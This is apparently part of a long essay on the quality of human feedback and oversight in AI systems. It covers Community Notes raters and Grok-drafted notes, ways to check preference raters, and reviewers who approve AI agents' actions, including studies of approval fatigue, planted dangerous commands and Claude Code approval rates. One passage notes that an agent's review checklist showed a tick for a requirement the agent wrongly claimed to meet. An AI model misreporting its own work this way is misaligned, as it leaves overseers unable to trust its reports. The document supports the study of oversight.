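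The validity rule offers little protection against such a campaign. Ratings made after a note becomes Helpful usually don't affect the rater's score, so people who join late risk little, but their ratings can still take the note down. The operator of a similar system could keep late ratings but require a fresh sample of randomly invited raters to confirm any removal, so that people who rushed to the note because it was public couldn't remove it by themselves.

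A simulation by Truong and colleagues (2025), summarised by Wack and colleagues, suggests that biased raters can keep many helpful notes from being published. Truong and colleagues generated artificial ratings with patterns similar to the real ones, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. Under realistic assumptions, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes. With strong polarisation and favouritism towards one's own side, the share reached 80%. Coordinated raters making up 5% to 20% of the population could completely suppress helpful notes on chosen subjects. These percentages depend on how the simulated raters behave, so they do not measure how often helpful notes go unpublished on X.

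### Ratings that guide notes written by AI

These ratings now also guide text written by AI. In June 2025, X began letting outside developers connect AI systems that write notes. The systems can't rate notes, as Indicator pointed out in October 2025, so every extra note adds to the work of human raters, who already had a backlog. In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which the language model Grok drafts a note and revises it using people's ratings and written suggestions.

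De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, collected every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. After an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note from the post, its replies and other sources, and contributors rate it. The algorithm needs at least five ratings to score a draft. The system replaces a draft with Not Helpful status fairly readily, but changes a Helpful one only for a strong reason. X also tells people whether the system accepted or rejected their suggestions, which is feedback about whether the suggestions were used.

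| | Collaborative notes | Notes by AI alone | Notes by people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached Helpful status | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |

Collaborative notes did worst, though the comparison may be unfair to them. More than three quarters of the posts they covered had no other proposed note, perhaps because those posts were harder to correct. It is clearer that collaborative notes had too few raters. Half had five or fewer, even counting everyone who rated any version, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

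Later versions scored higher than the first drafts, and De and colleagues credit the human input, but part of the gain may be luck. The system mostly replaces drafts that got poor ratings, and some of those drafts will have been rated by unusually harsh raters. The next version would then tend to score higher even if Grok had changed nothing important, just as the low-scoring flower labellers improved without seeing a score. Having some raters rate the old version again alongside the new one would show how much of the gain came from the revision.

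The suggestions that Grok adopted most often were not clearly the most useful. It used 37.7% of the criticisms of a note's sources, but these had no statistically clear link with a higher score in the next version. Challenges to the note's main claim and comments on whether the post needed a note did have such a link. The analysis covered only 285 revisions, so it is uncertain which kinds of suggestion help most. Still, contributors who see only whether the system accepted their suggestion may learn what Grok tends to adopt rather than what improves a note.

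The raters who guide these revisions are also a select group. Among those who rated collaborative notes, 83% had already earned the ability to write notes. They had made an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people rating other notes, and their viewpoints were more polarised. Most of them had therefore spent a long time under a scoring system that rewards ratings that match a note's outcome.

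De and colleagues did not test for conformity or avoidance, but their effects on this process are fairly easy to predict. Suppose 70% of raters find a draft helpful but expect it to fail, and half of those rate it down to protect their scores. Only 35% then rate it helpful. If the draft ends up as Not Helpful, the system will look for a replacement, and Grok may remove an accurate but unpopular correction. Each round could move the note closer to what raters think others will accept, and the helpfulness score would rise because it measures that same acceptance.

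If raters avoided claims that are hard to check, the process would slow down. When 20 people open a draft and 40% of them rate it, the algorithm has eight ratings, which is enough to score it. If the claim is hard to check and only 20% rate it, the algorithm has four, which is too few. The draft then gets no verdict to prompt a revision, however many mistakes it contains. Grok's notes on easy claims would keep improving, but its notes on difficult ones would remain first drafts.

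De and colleagues recommend carrying ratings forward from one version to the next and inviting earlier raters back. Returning raters can say whether a revision fixed the problem they saw, which new raters can't. But the invitation shouldn't reveal how others rated the draft, and an operator that scores raters should exclude these second ratings. Otherwise, people who disliked the first version would have a reason to approve the second because they expect it to pass.

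## Guiding preference comparisons that have no answer key

Community Notes raters can compare their rating of a note with the status it later reaches. Raters who choose the better of two AI answers may never learn whether they chose correctly, because there may be no correct choice. An operator can still check whether these raters are reading carefully and can influence how they choose, but telling them that a choice was wrong may do more harm than good.

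### What a correction would teach

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tell a friend that they can't come to her wedding. The chatbot writes a warm draft and a brief one, and 70% of people who read both carefully prefer the warm one. If the operator treats the warm draft as correct, a careful rater has a 30% chance of being told "You were wrong", compared with 50% for a rater who clicks at random. Careful raters who chose the brief draft made no mistake, since they were asked which draft they preferred.

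Such corrections can also distort the training data by making a mild preference look overwhelming. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference for the warm draft corresponds to a lead of 0.85 points. If raters learn from the corrections to choose warm drafts 97% of the time, their lead in the reward model grows to 3.5 points.

An operator without an answer key can compare a rater's choice with an expert's, with the majority's or with the rater's own earlier choice. Raters who are shown the expert's choice learn the expert's taste, which is useful only if the operator wants everyone to apply it. Raters who are shown the majority's choice learn to predict other people, as may happen with the Community Notes score. Raters who are told that they contradicted themselves may try to remember their earlier choices, or adopt an easy habit such as always choosing the longer response. All three comparisons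 can help the operator measure how careful raters are, but it is safer not to report the results to raters item by item.

### Checking raters against an expert or themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how many comparisons an operator has to check to find careless raters. They assume that a rater reads a fraction η of the comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If careful raters prefer the first answer with probability p and the expert prefers it with probability e, then

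chance of agreeing with the expert = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(e − ½).

In the wedding example, with p and e both at 0.7, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time. A rater who reads only 80% of the comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time, and one who always guesses agrees 50%. If every comparison were this close, telling the first two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 10,000 checked items.

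The formula also shows why an agreement rate, such as the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, is hard to interpret. The rate would be the same whether the workers read every comparison but had somewhat different tastes from the researchers, or read only half and would have agreed 76% of the time if they had read them all.

Real datasets include clearer comparisons. Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest error any test could achieve on four preference datasets, even if the expert knew exactly how popular each answer was. Three of the datasets needed 100 to 500 checked items per rater to bring the error down to a reasonable level. The fourth, in which most preferences were clear, needed far fewer. For a rater who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check could therefore mean reviewing several hundred. An operator who can pay experts to review that many could hire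 them to do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

The researchers propose showing raters some of the same comparisons twice and counting how often they make the same choice, which they call self-consistency monitoring. They allow for occasional changes of mind by assuming that even a careful rater picks at random with a small probability δ, which gives

chance of repeating a choice = ½ + ½η(1 − δ).

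If δ is 0.02, a fully careful rater repeats 99% of their choices, one who reads 80% of the comparisons repeats 89.2%, and one who guesses repeats 50%. These rates are much further apart than the expert agreement rates. With 60 repeated items, an operator who flags anyone with three or more contradictions would wrongly flag about 2% of fully careful raters and miss about 4% of those who read only 80% of the comparisons. In simulations with δ up to 0.2, the method usually beat the best possible expert check, especially on a dataset full of close comparisons.

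This advantage depends on careless raters choosing at random. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer is perfectly consistent without reading anything. Swapping the answers' positions the second time would expose this habit, but not the habit of always choosing the longer answer. To catch that, the operator needs some pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

A low score can also be misleading. A rater who repeats 90% of choices may have read everything but changed their mind on close calls (δ = 0.2), or may have answered about 18% of the comparisons without reading them (δ = 0.02). The operator could estimate δ from raters known to be diligent, and include a "too close to call" button so that indecision isn't mistaken for carelessness. Leaving several days between repeats would make raters less likely to remember their first answer.

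### Turning a check into effort

Checking raters improves their work only if they have a reason to care about the result. Liu and colleagues also studied how to base pay on the check. In their model, the operator announces a pay scheme, and the rater decides how much care to take by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The operator sees only the result of the check. A bonus contract pays a fixed extra amount to raters who repeat enough of their choices, while a linear contract pays a little more for each repeated choice.

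Suppose the operator repeats 50 comparisons and pays a £30 bonus to raters who make the same choice on at least 45 of them. Reading a fraction η of the batch carefully costs the rater effort worth £20 × η², and δ is again 0.02. (These amounts are invented, and this rater cares only about average earnings.)

| Share read carefully | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Almost 100% | £10.00 |
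| 93% | 98% | £12.00 |
| 80% | 54% | £3.50 |
| 50% | 0.6% | −£4.80 |
| 0% | Almost 0% | £0 |

The rater does best by reading about 93% of the comparisons, because a little carelessness saves effort and barely lowers the chance of a bonus. A bonus that is too small can fail to encourage any care. If the operator halves the bonus to £15, the rater does best by guessing every answer, because no amount of care would raise the expected bonus enough to justify the effort.

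Under a linear contract, the operator would get the rater to read the same 93% of comparisons carefully by paying about 76p for each percentage point of consistency. At half that rate, the rater would still read about 47% carefully. Linear pay is therefore safer than a bonus when the operator doesn't know how much effort the work takes, though a bonus gives raters a clear target.

The main theoretical result concerns raters who dislike uncertain pay. Even a careful rater can miss a bonus through bad luck, and the operator has to compensate for that risk. Liu and colleagues compare the operator's gain with what it would be if the operator could observe care directly. With n repeated items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

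1/√(n log n) for a bonus contract, and 1/n for a linear contract.

At these rates, going from 100 repeated items to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its previous size under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a bonus contract. More checking helps less with a bonus because raters respond to a more precise test by working closer to the passing mark. No contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than a linear one. If raters care only about their average pay, a linear contract has no shortfall, however few items the operator checks.

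In the paper's numerical example, the rater would ideally read 94% of the comparisons carefully. The figures imply that an operator using a linear contract with only ten repeated items would lose roughly 0.4% of the ideal gain. That operator would have little reason to pay for hundreds of checks, even though the theory shows that more checks always help.

These results come from theory and simulation, and no raters worked under either contract. The four datasets were used to measure how close the comparisons were, mostly through estimates from AI models' scores. Real raters may not know how their effort affects their chances of earning a bonus, and some will be careful without one. For example, a bonus did not clearly help the flower labellers.

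### Choosing gold questions for preferences

Some comparisons are so one-sided that almost every careful rater will choose the same answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these comparisons can serve as gold questions, used to check whether raters are careful, if they look like the rest of the work. Failing on a near-tie doesn't show that a rater was careless, and a question that is obviously a test shows only how the rater behaves when tested.

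To find suitable pairs of answers, they use an existing reward model to estimate how likely people are to prefer one answer over the other. They pick the pairs whose estimates are closest to 0% or 100%, and suggest having human experts remove any bad ones. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs with the most certain estimates. In one of those datasets, though, the recorded preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

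The researchers then tested two kinds of check on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. They earned £1, plus a 50p bonus if they got both gold questions right. Half the raters saw the gold questions in their ordinary form. The other half saw the same questions with an added line that identified them as attention checks and gave the response to select.

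| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven items, raters who passed | Accuracy, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Labelled as an attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, with a gap of 11.1 percentage points rather than 7. The difference of about 4 points is less than a third of one question per rater, which could easily be chance in groups this small. One of the labelled checks also required raters to select a response that gave advice on humiliating a former partner, so a conscientious rater could have failed it by following the main instruction to select the safer response.

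Both groups could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether a bonus makes raters more careful. Also, the raters judged safety, where the answers were fairly clear, rather than matters of taste.

The most certain items are also usually the easiest, so a rater could pass by reading just enough to spot an obviously dangerous response, while guessing whenever both responses look acceptable. The reward model's bias can also get into the key. If the model strongly favours long answers, some of the "certain" items will reward raters for choosing the longer response, so this key needs the same independent check as any other. Repeated comparisons can cover the close calls that gold questions leave out.

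### Steering raters towards one way of judging

Even careful raters may judge by a different criterion from the one the training method assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to judge by the assumed criterion. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains a point per coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths.

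Raters can compare two paths by the score so far or by decision quality, meaning how close each path comes to the best total that was possible from the start. Suppose the vehicle begins five moves from the destination. One path takes three moves, picks up a coin and ends six moves away. The other takes three moves straight towards the destination and ends two moves away. The first has the higher score so far (−2 against −3) but can finish with only 42 points, while the second can finish with 45. If raters choose the second path because of its higher possible total, a training method based on the assumption that they compared scores so far will produce a wrong estimate of what they value.

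The researchers tried to steer people's choices by displaying the relevant number beside each path, training people to calculate and use it, or only rewording the question. They then tested whether these choices fitted the intended criterion better, and taught an AI system the game's true rewards better, than a control group's choices.

| Method | Intended criterion | People (steered, control) | Choices moved towards it? | System learned better? |
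|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Score so far | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Decision quality | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Score so far | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| | Decision quality | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Score so far | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Decision quality | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Score so far | 9, 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
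| | Decision quality | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the number worked even though nobody told participants to use it. But an operator can only display it if they already know the true rewards, and then they don't need to learn them from people. Training is more practical, though it can be tiring. In the new game, people trained on decision quality found it harder to stay focused than those trained on the score so far (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale), which may be why their training didn't carry over.

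The p-values make the smaller experiments look more certain than they are. The tests treated each choice as independent, but in the training experiment ten people supplied nearly 500 choices per group, so one or two unusual people could have strongly affected the results. The researchers also judged the last column from graphs rather than with a statistical test.

Rewording the question was the easiest method and had the least predictable effect. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as its score. This wording did not significantly move choices towards that criterion, but did move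 them towards decision quality. An operator should therefore test a new question on a small group before using it, even if its meaning seems obvious.

The difference between these two criteria rarely matters when raters compare chatbot answers, because most of those comparisons involve a single response. It matters more when raters compare long sequences of actions by an AI agent. Raters may then disagree about whether to prefer an agent that made a reckless decision and got lucky or one that made a sensible decision that turned out badly.

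### When guidance dictates the answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their goals without changing the goals. They could separate the two because they had given everyone the same goal, a high score in the game. When raters compare real AI answers, nobody knows the raters' goals beforehand, so an operator could replace their preferences while believing it had only clarified them.

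The participants' own opinions are one sign of which has happened. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to judge by decision quality rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 on average. Those trained to judge by the score so far averaged 4.2, yet their choices still moved towards it. The first group apparently learned a more exact way to do what they already wanted, while the second often followed a rule they didn't believe in. The system also learned worse from the second group's choices, although the researchers attribute this to the limited information about rewards that the score so far provides.

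Operators face the same issue when they choose between a vague standard, such as "Choose the more helpful answer", and a clear rule, such as "Choose the answer that gives a source for every medical claim". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which raters had wide discretion over principles such as helpfulness and often interpreted them differently. A rule removes much of that variation and gives the operator an answer key, which makes accuracy feedback and bonuses possible. But the resulting data show how well raters applied the rule and contain little about whether users want a source for every medical claim.

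The choice between a clear rule and a vague standard matters more when raters earn a bonus for matching the key. The bonus rewards careful reading if the rule is clear, but with a vague standard it rewards guessing how whoever wrote the key understood "helpful". An operator could separate the effects of the guidance and the bonus by randomly assigning raters to four groups, giving each group the rule or the standard, with or without a bonus. It should score their choices against both the rule and the choices of ordinary users, since a group could improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

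Before training raters to follow a rule, the operator can ask them to choose freely on a sample of comparisons. If 90% of their careful choices already fit the rule, training will mostly remove careless mistakes. If only 55% fit, the operator is setting a policy, which may be justified for safety or legal reasons. The operator should then describe the data as a record of that policy rather than of human preferences, and consider whether it needs preference raters at all.

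According to research cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people often change their answers when they believe they are shaping a learning system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have. Raters asked "Which answer do you prefer?" may therefore answer "Which answer should an AI give?" instead. It is better for operators to say explicitly which question they want answered.

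### Asking raters to draw on their own experience

Some guidance aims to bring out differences between raters. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested a way of getting people to think about their own lives before judging whether social media posts were harmful. Each of the 104 participants rated ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale. The researchers had written the posts so that participants' backgrounds were likely to affect their interpretations.

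Sixty participants first read a short story about a local dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that celebrated a minority religious holiday. A chatbot then asked them up to five questions about their connection to the subject and turned their replies into a first-person account, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without these steps. About half of each group had been selected for direct experience of the topic.

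| | With the conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Posts rated "not harmful" | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Relevance of own identity or experience (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.066 | 0.111 |

The differences in average harm (p = 0.029) and relevance (p = 0.041) are unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups had a different mix of topics. Immigration posts made up 60% of the ratings with the conversation and 45% of those without it. Comparing the same posts across the two groups avoids this problem, and 25 of the 30 posts got higher harm ratings with the conversation.

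The reason the ratings rose is less clear. The conversation may have reminded people of things they knew, or it may have led them to think the researchers expected them to find harm. Munir and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely because ratings of the same post became more varied, whereas pressure towards one answer should make people agree. But such pressure can also make ratings more varied. If 80% of people call a post harmless and a hint leads a quarter of them to call it harmful instead, the split becomes 60 to 40, so people disagree more even though everyone who changed their answer changed it in the same direction.

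The written explanations offer some support for the researchers' view. In a subsample of 24 people who had not been selected for direct experience, those who had the conversation were about 38 percentage points more likely to mention lived experience, often of a different kind from the one the researchers had screened for. Selecting people by background made no significant difference to their harm ratings (p = 0.61), so an operator who recruits varied raters may still get similar judgements if the task never prompts them to use what they know.

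The study involved harm ratings, so it doesn't show how such a conversation would affect comparisons between AI answers. This kind of conversation could suit a project meant to record a range of views. It would be a poor choice where raters must apply one policy consistently, because the drop in agreement would then be a problem.

Discussion between raters can hide the same differences. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer one answer, and raters work in groups of three, with each group recording its majority's choice for all three members. That answer's share of the recorded choices rises to 78%, although nobody has changed their preference or read more carefully. Munir and colleagues showed participants other people's ratings and reasons only after they had finished their own ratings. Operators can do the same, then use the independent choices for training and the discussion to find unclear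 instructions or missed facts.

### When a rater's preferences change

If a short conversation can change people's judgements, their mood may do so too. For example, a rater distressed by an hour of reading abusive messages might favour a cautious refusal that they would have found unhelpful before reading them. None of the experiments above tested this, so an operator shouldn't correct or discard ratings on the assumption that it is true.

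Repeated comparisons could test whether distress from disturbing material affects raters' choices. Some raters would compare a harmless pair of answers before and after their usual share of disturbing material, while others would compare the same pair before and after equally long but ordinary work. Tiredness would affect both groups, but if distress also matters, the first group should change its choices more often, and perhaps mostly in one direction.

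The possibility also affects pay. If disturbing material led a careful rater to reverse 10% of repeated choices, the earlier cutoff of three contradictions in 60 would have about a 95% chance of flagging that rater as careless. A consistency bonus would then pay less to the people who got the most disturbing material. Until an operator knows whether this happens, it should compare each rater's consistency only with that of others who did similar work, and ask what changed before withholding any pay.

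## Keeping people accurate when they approve an AI system's work

Unlike someone labelling an image, a reviewer checking an AI system's work starts with a proposed answer. Approving it usually takes one click, while rejecting it means working out what is wrong and often fixing it. Most proposals are fine, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will still be right most of the time. Reviewers also rarely hear about the errors they let through, because it may be weeks before anyone notices them, if anyone does.

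Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the reviewer is often also the user, who wants the job finished. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention. They base their argument on earlier research, not a new experiment, but other researchers have measured how well people catch an AI system's errors.

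### When rejecting takes more work than approving

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked each figure correct or incorrect.

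The experiment randomly varied three things. Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. Half could earn a 75p bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the rest. The researchers measured performance on the other seven suggestions, four of which were wrong.

| Change | Accuracy | Correct suggestions rejected (overcorrection) | Wrong suggestions accepted |
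|---|---|---|---|
| Having to enter the right figure | 68%, against 66% without | Fewer | More |
| Bonus for the top 10% | No meaningful change | Very slightly more | No meaningful change |
| Wrong suggestions at the start | No meaningful change | Very slightly more | No meaningful change |

The extra typing made workers more likely to accept whatever the AI suggested. They accepted more of its errors but overcorrected less, so their overall accuracy rose by two points. That gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. An operator who looked only at accuracy would miss that the requirement let more errors through.

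Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people should judge the suggestions and another should correct the rejected ones. If that costs too much, an operator could let reviewers reject with one click and ask for details later, or ask for a short reason whether they approve or reject.

Money could still help despite the bonus result, since the prize was small and only one worker in ten could win it. Some workers may also have lacked the knowledge to do better. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which emissions to count.

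Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical workers did. This finding is a weak basis for choosing reviewers, because fewer than half of the workers answered the survey about their views, and people with different attitudes to AI may differ in other ways.

### Confident reviewers who miss errors

Checking an AI agent's work is harder than checking one figure, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. The researchers had warned the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

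People fixed these silent errors in 28 of 71 cases. The share they fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but their confidence hardly varied. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

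In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the error. For example, one program left out refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, people had such evidence and misread it. A list of the requirements that the tests don't cover might help here, but an instruction to "check carefully" is unlikely to help much.

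Participants in the study also received a form of accuracy feedback: after three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent errors before the feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards. They checked about as often as before, but they targeted their checks better and better understood what those checks showed. Since everyone received the feedback, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so the feedback seems to have helped people find errors without making them better judges of their own work.

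Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to help reviewers by changing the display. Their agent searched the web to answer questions such as how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The original display listed the agent's steps alongside screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the question's requirements, the agent's assumptions, and links from each requirement and assumption to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and average ratings.

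| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the old one, and made two more correct judgements only because they accepted two more right answers. The clearest change was that people who missed an error were more confident with the new display, though this difference was barely statistically significant. With twelve participants, the overall differences in accuracy, speed and confidence could all be due to chance.

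The checklist may have reassured people when it shouldn't have. It relied on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable. An operator testing a new review screen should therefore count the errors reviewers catch, because speed and confidence can improve while that number stays the same.

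### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In all of these studies, about half or more of the outputs that counted were wrong. Errors may be far rarer in real use, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

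*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) traced the extra misses to a change in bias. People could still tell the images apart as well as before, but they needed stronger evidence before they reported a target. The experiment with fake identity cards had much the same result.

This change is sensible for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The table shows three ways a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 could judge 10,000 actions, 100 of them bad.

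| Reviewer's policy | Bad actions caught | Good actions rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Make the fewest mistakes overall | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Treat a miss as 99 times worse than a wrong rejection | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 |

The reviewer who makes the fewest mistakes overall lets through 90 of the 100 bad actions, and hardly does better than someone who approves everything without looking. An operator that scores or pays reviewers by overall accuracy therefore rewards them for approving nearly everything. It is better to report missed errors and wrong rejections separately, and to state how many wrong rejections the operator would accept to prevent one missed error.

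### Planting known errors

Airport screeners face the same problem, because they almost never see a real weapon. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener finds out straight away whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see targets more often and learn about misses they would otherwise never discover.

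Research by Wolfe and colleagues supports a version of this remedy. In their 2007 experiments, several attempts to make people more willing to report rare targets failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and feedback on every answer did work. People then stayed more willing to report targets during later periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tried such a burst with 125 new American airport officers. The officers detected more threats in simulated bags after the burst than before it, and were also more willing to call a bag suspicious. All the officers did the blocks in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain. The burst came in one block, whereas threat image projection scatters fake weapons through ordinary work.

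In the study of coding agents, people fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that one visible failure may keep people alert only briefly, so reviewers may need frequent reminders. However, the second figure comes from only six people, which is far too few to determine how often to give reminders.

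For someone approving an agent's actions, a planted error would be a harmful request that the agent never made. If the reviewer approved it, the system would have to prevent the action from running, and could then show a message such as "That was a test. The command would have deleted the customer database, which you can tell from the folder name." Reviewers who reject a planted error also need to know that it was a test, or they may waste time investigating it. The operator should keep both the approvals and the rejections out of the agent's training data, since the agent didn't make these requests.

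Planted errors add little reviewing time. If one real action in 1,000 is bad, adding 19 planted errors per 1,000 actions raises the rate of bad items to about one in 50. At two minutes per item, the planted errors add 38 minutes to about 33 hours of work. Writing them takes longer, because they have to resemble the errors that matter. In the greenhouse gas experiment, planting swapped digits would have trained people to find the errors they already caught most often, but would not have helped with the rules they misunderstood.

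Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", warn of other problems. Monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may later use the scores to judge performance, which would give reviewers a reason to concentrate on spotting the tests. They suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or more training. That seems wiser than a penalty, at least until the operator knows that the tests are fair.

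The greatest harm may be that reviewers reject more good work. Suppose that, before the planting starts, a reviewer catches 50% of bad actions and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. Afterwards, the reviewer catches 70% and wrongly rejects 6.3%. The reviewer has become stricter but no better at telling good actions from bad (sensitivity, or d′, is about 2.05 in both cases). Among 10,000 real actions with 10 bad ones, the reviewer now catches seven instead of five but rejects about 629 good actions instead of 200, which is about 215 more wrong rejections for each extra bad action caught.

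Wrongly rejecting more good actions is reasonable if the bad actions would wipe a hospital's records, but not if they would misfile an invoice. The operator can't measure these wrongful rejections from the scores on the planted errors, which would only rise from 50% to 70%. To see the whole effect, the operator needs an expert to recheck a sample of the actions rejected before and after the planting began.

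### What a 97% approval rate means

Developers of AI agents can easily count how often users approve an agent's requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97% and describes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

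An approval rate can't show whether a reviewer is accurate without knowing how many requests deserved approval. The three imaginary reviewers below each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful.

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 99% | 10 | 0 |
| Careful, but a little too strict | 97% | 8 | 22 |
| Rejects 3% at random, without reading | 97% | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average |

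The perfect reviewer has the highest approval rate. The second and third reviewers have the same rate, although one catches most of the harmful requests and the other almost none. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Its users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, so they don't approve everything. But a plan is partly a matter of taste, so someone can reject one without having found an error.

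Some users also supervise the agent without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder calls the increase small. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it looks wrong may be paying more attention than someone who clicks "approve" every minute.

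Planted errors give much better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The alarming overall figure may exaggerate how careless people are with their own files. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers rejected, so nobody can work out how well they told dangerous requests from harmless ones. The fall during long sessions looks like fatigue, but testers who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one may have been clicking quickly from the start.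 Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

The company could test feedback with a small change to the same set-up. It could take the testers who approved the dangerous command, tell a random half of them what they had missed, and plant a second dangerous command later in the session. It would also have to count the harmless requests each half rejected, to find out whether the message had made people more discerning or only more suspicious.

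### Giving reviewers less to check

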